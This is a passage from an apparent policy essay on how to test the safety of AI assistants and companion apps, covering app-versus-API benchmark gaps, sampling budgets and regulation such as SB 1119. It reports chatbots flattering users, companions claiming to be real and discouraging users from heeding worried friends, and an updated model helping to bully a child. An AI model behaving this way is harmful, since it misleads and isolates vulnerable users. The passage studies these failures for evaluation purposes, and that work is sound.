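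Steel and colleagues describe the safety of the developer version as a floor for all the apps built on it, which holds for apps that add protections and change nothing else. But a persona app also adds a character, and perhaps fine-tuning, and either can make the app less safe than the model. Even a single sentence of instructions can have a large effect, as AISI found when it told models never to admit to being AI.

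### The same questions in the app and the developer's interface

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the consumer apps and the developer interfaces (APIs). They matched the models as closely as public information allowed, turned off memory, and sent each question to the app and the API at nearly the same time. They repeated everything five times.

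Most of the nine benchmarks measured ability, such as school maths and general knowledge. The apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average than the developer's interface, and their answers were less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The biggest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which used 100 personal disputes from Reddit. Each dispute had two versions, one where the person asking was in the right and one where they were in the wrong. A sycophantic chatbot takes that person's side in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the person's side both times 28.4 percentage points more often in the app than through the developer's interface, and one version of Gemini 19 points more often.

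That matters for people who confide in assistants, like the man who talks about his family every night and is always told that someone else was in the wrong. A model-level test of Haiku would have greatly underestimated this risk. The finding also shows that an app can be worse than its model without being fine-tuned for role-play. However, companies don't reveal exactly which model answers each message, so some of the gap could come from differences between models.

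*LLM Spirals of Delusion* made a similar comparison for conversations with delusional users. According to Steel and colleagues, it found large differences between the chat app and the developer's interface, and concluded that testing only the developer's interface isn't enough to judge how a chatbot affects real people.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by imitating the app, adding versions of the companies' hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. The average size of the gap in scores, regardless of direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, but outside evaluators would usually face the same difficulty.

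*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises auditors to test a copy of a chatbot only if they can reproduce the original closely. It gives Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot whose base model is publicly known, as an example of a good candidate. Makers of persona apps seldom publish that much, so copying the girl's app would require a lot of guesswork.

Tests of a model can partly predict how products built on it behave. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by their scores in the apps and again by their scores through the developers' interfaces. On a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.96). On another test, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. Model tests can therefore be good at finding large differences between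 apps but nearly useless for small ones. The Canadian audit fits this pattern, since Claude was far safer than Gemini in both versions. But these assistants run on much the same models as the developers' interfaces. Model rankings would probably be less predictive for persona apps, given how differently Llama, Qwen and Gemma responded to the same role-play training.

Even an accurate prediction can soon be out of date if the model is updated. Google released a new version of one of its Gemini models while Steel and colleagues were working, so they repeated their tests of the developer version. The overall success rate of attempts to get harmful responses rose only from 58% to 62%. But attempts to get self-harm content succeeded in 4 of 12 conversations, down from 10 of 12, and attempts to get help with bullying a child succeeded in 6 of 6, up from 1 of 6. A company that moved its app to the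 new model might have made its chatbot safer for a teenager thinking about self-harm but more likely to help someone bully a child, and it couldn't have detected either change from the overall success rate.

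## How to choose which systems to test

Hundreds of persona apps are on the market and any of them can change its model without notice, so evaluators have to choose which to test. A good choice depends on what they want to learn. Evaluators who want to estimate how unsafe the whole field is, for instance to tell a government how often AI conversations go wrong, need a sample that resembles what people use, including the many conversations in which nothing happens. Those who want to find faults that a company can repair can skip such conversations and test situations that seem dangerous, such as a user with an eating disorder planning to fast, but the failures they find won't show how common failure is.

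### Dividing 100 tests

Evaluators who want an estimate can use stratified sampling. They split their list into groups of similar systems, test some from every group, and weight each group's results by how much people use its systems. This keeps small groups from being left out by chance. They should also always include the largest products, because a random draw of ten products from a list of 300 would have a 97% chance of leaving out ChatGPT.

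Suppose an evaluator can run 100 test conversations. Assistants account for 80% of use, large persona platforms for 15% and small apps for 5%. Unsafe replies occur in 2% of conversations with assistants, 20% of those with the platforms and 50% of those with the small apps. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much closer together. The overall rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 50%, or 7.1%. The table shows three ways to divide the tests.

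| | In proportion to use | Neyman allocation | In proportion to unsafe conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 80 | 57 | 23 |
| Large persona platforms | 15 | 30 | 42 |
| Small apps | 5 | 13 | 35 |
| Unsafe conversations the evaluator would expect to see | 7 | 14 | 26 |
| Typical chance error in the overall estimate | 2.3 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

Sampling in proportion to use is the simplest method, but it puts 80 tests on assistants, where nearly every result is "safe". Neyman allocation sets each group's number of tests in proportion to its share of use times the standard deviation of its results, which measures how much they vary. For a yes-or-no result with an unsafe rate of *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). That gives 0.14 for assistants, 0.40 for the platforms and 0.50 for small apps. Multiplying these by each group's share of use gives 0.112, 0.060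 and 0.025, which add up to 0.197. Assistants therefore get 0.112 ÷ 0.197, or 57%, of the tests.

This is the most precise way to estimate the overall rate with 100 tests. A proportional sample would need about 134 tests to be as precise. About 14 of the 100 conversations in the Neyman sample would be unsafe, which is double the true rate across all AI conversations, so the evaluator has to weight the results by use afterwards.

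Neyman allocation also requires a rough estimate of how often each group gives unsafe replies, and a small pilot can give a misleading one. If the evaluator first tried ten conversations with assistants, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no unsafe replies. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would give no further tests to assistants, the products that most people use. It is safer to base the initial estimates on earlier studies and set a minimum number of tests for every group.

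Dividing the 100 tests by where unsafe conversations happen takes account of both the rate of unsafe conversations and the number of users. Assistants contribute 1.6 of the 7.1 percentage points, the platforms 3.0 and small apps 2.5, so they get 23, 42 and 35 tests, as shown in the table. If all 100 tests went to small apps, about 50 would turn up something unsafe, but many of those might show the same fault, and repairing it would help few people.

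Under that division, the evaluator would have a 63% chance of finding nothing wrong with the assistants if it chose their 23 conversations at random. It doesn't need a representative sample, so it can improve its chances by choosing harder situations. It also makes sense to give fewer tests to companies that are unlikely to fix anything. If makers of small apps were half as likely as the others to act on a result, their share would fall from 35 tests to about 21.

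If all three groups had the same unsafe rate, all three methods would give 80, 15 and 5. The case for testing persona apps more than their share of use therefore depends on evidence that they are less safe, or at least less predictable, than assistants. Wei and colleagues found some evidence of this, but for difficult questions rather than ordinary chats.

### Severity, and apps on nobody's list

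The table treats every unsafe conversation as equally bad, but a plan for stopping epilepsy medicine is far more dangerous than a compliment that breaks a rule against flattery. If unsafe conversations with assistants were on average five times as serious as the others, the fault-finding budget would become 59, 22 and 19. If those on small apps were five times as serious, it would become 9, 18 and 73. Because a judgement about severity can matter as much as the choice of formula, evaluators should publish their weights so that others can try different ones. Risks such as AI-assisted pandemics don't fit this calculation because nobody has a reliable estimate of their probability. Funders would do better to give them a separate budget.

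How widely people use each kind of system is uncertain too. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 8% had used one. The countries and ages differ, but most of the ninefold gap probably comes from what each survey counted as a companion. In the Australian survey, 79% had used either a companion or an assistant, and just over half of those children had used one for "companion-type purposes", such as talking about their feelings or asking for health advice.

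Under all three methods, an app that nobody has listed gets no tests. An evaluator could reserve ten of the 100 tests for such apps and divide the other 90 by Neyman's method. The typical error would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1 points, which is worth accepting for the chance to find an app much worse than any on the list.

Evaluators can look for unlisted apps by surveying users. The Australian survey found that 5% of children had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. These add up to 6.7%, so more than 1% of children seem to have used only other companions, though this figure is rough because of rounding. Even this survey of 1,950 children is small for the purpose, since 0.3% is about six children. Evaluators could also search an app store with words a lonely teenager might type, or follow links people share in role-play forums.

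### Characters, users and updates

After picking an app, the evaluator has to choose which characters to test. One platform may offer hundreds of thousands, and popular ones often give less safe answers. If the platform shows how many chats each character has had, the evaluator can make a character's chance of selection proportional to that number. The average result would then describe a typical conversation instead of a typical character.

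Evaluators usually learn more by spreading conversations across many characters than by talking repeatedly to a few. Suppose an evaluator has ten conversations with each of ten characters, and the results for the same character have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 conversations then provide about as much information as one conversation with each of 27 different characters, because 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27. Similarly, if all 13 tests that Neyman allocation assigns to small apps in the worked example went to one app, they would reveal little about the rest.

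Testing every combination of character, user and conversation length quickly becomes impractical. Four characters, four kinds of user and four lengths make 64 combinations. A Latin square needs only 16, pairing each character with each kind of user once and using each length once with each character and once with each kind of user. But it leaves 48 combinations untested, so if the only dangerous one is a stern ballet teacher talking to a girl with anorexia for the fortieth time, the evaluator will probably miss it. Evaluators can therefore add a few combinations that clinicians consider especially worrying.

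To test long-term use, evaluators could keep a small set of test accounts open for months, each with its own history. This is slow, but they could reuse the accounts whenever the app changes. They can't learn from a new account how an update affects someone whose companion has stored months of memories about her.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 10% to 30%, an evaluator needs about 62 conversations before an update and 62 after it. A monthly check with ten questions would catch only drastic changes. Evaluators should keep some questions secret, since a company could train its model on the published ones. They should also report each kind of harm separately, because an update can improve one kind of answer and worsen another while the total barely changes, as Steel and colleagues found with Gemini.

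### Who tests products already

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, tests products as a teenager would encounter them. Its testers found that AI companions often claimed to be real and to eat or sleep. When a user said friends were worried about how much they used the app, companions discouraged the user from listening to those friends. The testers easily obtained sexual content on Character.AI even with its teen protections on. They rated this whole class of products an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

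In October 2026, the organisation also rated an assistant, ChatGPT for Teens, an "unacceptable risk" because the product didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Parents can act on these ratings, but an evaluator can't use them to divide a budget because they don't show how often each product fails. Two products with the same rating may fail at very different rates.

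Academics have tested live apps too, and some companies test their own. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they regularly red-team every model in use, while Nomi and Chub AI did so for only some of theirs. Chub AI reported that its red-teaming led to no changes during the three months eSafety asked about.

Nobody planned these efforts as a whole. Two groups may test Character.AI in the same month while nobody tests the next 50 apps, and the groups' results are hard to combine because they ask different questions and use different definitions. If each group ran a shared set of conversations alongside its own, they could compare apps and still pursue their separate interests.

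### Who can make companies answer

Anyone can open an app and talk to it, but an outsider usually can't find out which model it runs on or what its filters check. A regulator can demand those facts, as eSafety did in its notices to four companion services. Chub AI, one of the four, used only "community fine-tuned" models, which members of a public platform such as Hugging Face had modified and shared. The company had trained 56% of them further, and it had no tools to detect self-harm in users' messages.

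The other three used mixtures:

| Service | Made by the company | Commercial, unmodified | Commercial, fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | 0% | 52% | 15% |
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | 0% |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | 0% | 17% |
| Chub AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This is unusually direct evidence that companion apps run on fine-tuned models from other developers, including some that anyone can download. But the percentages count each model equally, no matter how many of a service's chats it handles. "Commercial" models are also not necessarily open-weight. Chub AI, the clearest example of what supporters of the first view worry about, had reached only about eight of the 1,950 children surveyed.

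eSafety did not test the services or independently check the companies' answers to its notices. The companies also count user reports differently. Over three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm material and Chai confirmed 28. Chub AI has no comparable figure because its terms of service didn't mention self-harm, so such a report couldn't count as a breach. eSafety can, however, seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million for each breach of Australia's online safety rules.

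In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also require companies to answer questions without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they evaluate their chatbots' safety "when acting as companions" (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). That is the right question for companies that make assistants, but only Character Technologies is mainly a persona-app company, and none of the seven is obscure. In October 2026, the FTC separately demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

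California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The law has applied since January 2026 and requires a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't require anyone to test a chatbot, and the yearly count will be hard to interpret because a company that gets better at recognising distress will make more referrals.

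A second California law, SB 1119, changes this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI, which his parents are suing (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It replaces SB 243's rules for children with much longer ones, most of which start in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use a companion chatbot will have to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. A company that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why it did no other evaluation. That should discourage companies from running only one set of single questions.

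These companies will also need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. At the pace Sensor Tower estimated for early 2026, all companion apps together earn about $600 million a year. A company that made only companion apps would need more than four-fifths of that market to lose its exemption. Until 2032, the audits will therefore mostly cover the makers of assistants and other large companies, such as Meta, whose persona products are a small part of their business.

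The audits also mainly check whether a company has followed suitable policies. The auditor has to describe the company's tests of its safeguards, but the law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to run any. The full report stays confidential. The public gets a summary, the state's attorney general gets a more detailed summary and can obtain the full report for cause, and outside researchers get no special access. A company that bars children only has to check ages and publish how it does so, which leaves adults on role-play apps with SB 243's more basic protections.

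SB 1119 may do more to help find unknown harms. Companies that allow child users will have to let third parties report incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a complaints channel for all companion chatbots by 2028. That comes close to the public reporting scheme that would suit small apps. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

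The law will also change what evaluators need to test. By default, children's accounts will have no persistent memory, no push notifications, and limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, but a parent can change each setting. A test on an account with the default settings won't show what happens to a child whose parent has turned memory on, or to a child in another state.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover a different set of systems, those of large frontier developers. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

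| Measure | Who it covers | What it obtains | Tests of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety's notices | Four companion services | Answers about models, filters, staff and age checks | None by the regulator |
| FTC inquiry | Seven companies, mostly large | Answers about how they evaluate companion use | None required |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots in California | Crisis protocols and yearly referral counts | None required |
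| SB 1119 | Mainly companion chatbots that admit children | Risk assessments, and audits of larger companies | By the company |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The developer's own, for catastrophic risks |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover the 15-year-old girl's app, which a small company built from a downloaded Llama model. Starting in July 2027, if the app admits children in California, the company will have to assess the risks of any substantial update, but the company itself will decide which updates are substantial. No independent auditor has to examine the app before 2032. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

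### Cost, turnover and users who leave

Testing persona apps is expensive because someone has to create accounts, get past age checks and often type by hand. Suppose each conversation on a persona app costs four times as much as one with an assistant. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the evaluator would still use Neyman's formula, but divide each group's figure by the square root of its cost per conversation. The budget for 100 assistant conversations would then cover 40 with assistants, 11 on large platforms and 4 on small apps, and the typical chance error would rise to 2.8 points. Spending everything on assistants would reduce that error to 1.4 points, but the estimate would centre on 2% when the true rate is 7.1%. Persona apps are therefore worth including even at four times the cost, as long as their rates really are that much higher.

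The burden on app makers is a stronger objection. eSafety calls red-teaming every model best practice but recognises that companies may lack the skills, budget or staff. Nomi, for example, had seven employees. Ambrose (2026) adds in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that American states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, which could impose conflicting duties on companies. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

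SB 1119 reduces the burden on companies by accepting a risk assessment made for another law if its scope is similar. It also allows one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, which makes sense for ten versions of the same tutor. But a company with ten thousand characters on its platform might be tempted to treat villain and nurse characters as comparable, and the average result would hide the worst ones. A public body could save small companies more money by running a standard test for them, and it would have less reason to choose characters that are likely to do well.

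Apps also change so fast that a result may be out of date before anyone reads it. Chub AI left Australia at the start of October 2025, and by March 2026 Chai had stopped offering free access there. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to survive under licence, with Disney opening the bidding at $20 million. An evaluator who dropped Character.AI from the list could miss the same system under another name. Evaluators should record which model and version they tested wherever they can, and make a new list each time instead of updating the old one. What they learn about a kind of fault, such as praise for fasting, will often still be useful after the app in which they found it is gone.

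Finally, testing may drive users away from the apps that improve. In the worked example, suppose bad publicity pushes the large platforms to cut their unsafe rate from 20% to 10%, but some users find the new characters dull and leave for small apps, where the rate is 50%. If a quarter of the large platforms' users leave, the number of unsafe conversations doesn't change, and if fewer leave, it still falls.

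Nobody knows what the real fraction would be. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may gravitate towards chatbots with fewer safeguards, and cites the popularity of romantic and sexual role-play apps. That popularity shows there is demand for these apps, but not that safer products drove anyone to them. Some companies help users get round restrictions. eSafety reports that before Chub AI left Australia, it advised people there who searched for certain companions to use a VPN, which would hide their location.

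Researchers could measure this by asking teenagers in California, and in a state without such rules, which apps they use. They could ask shortly before California's rules for children start in July 2027 and again six months after. If the small apps' share grew only in California, evaluators would have a reason to move tests towards those apps, and some idea of how many tests to move.
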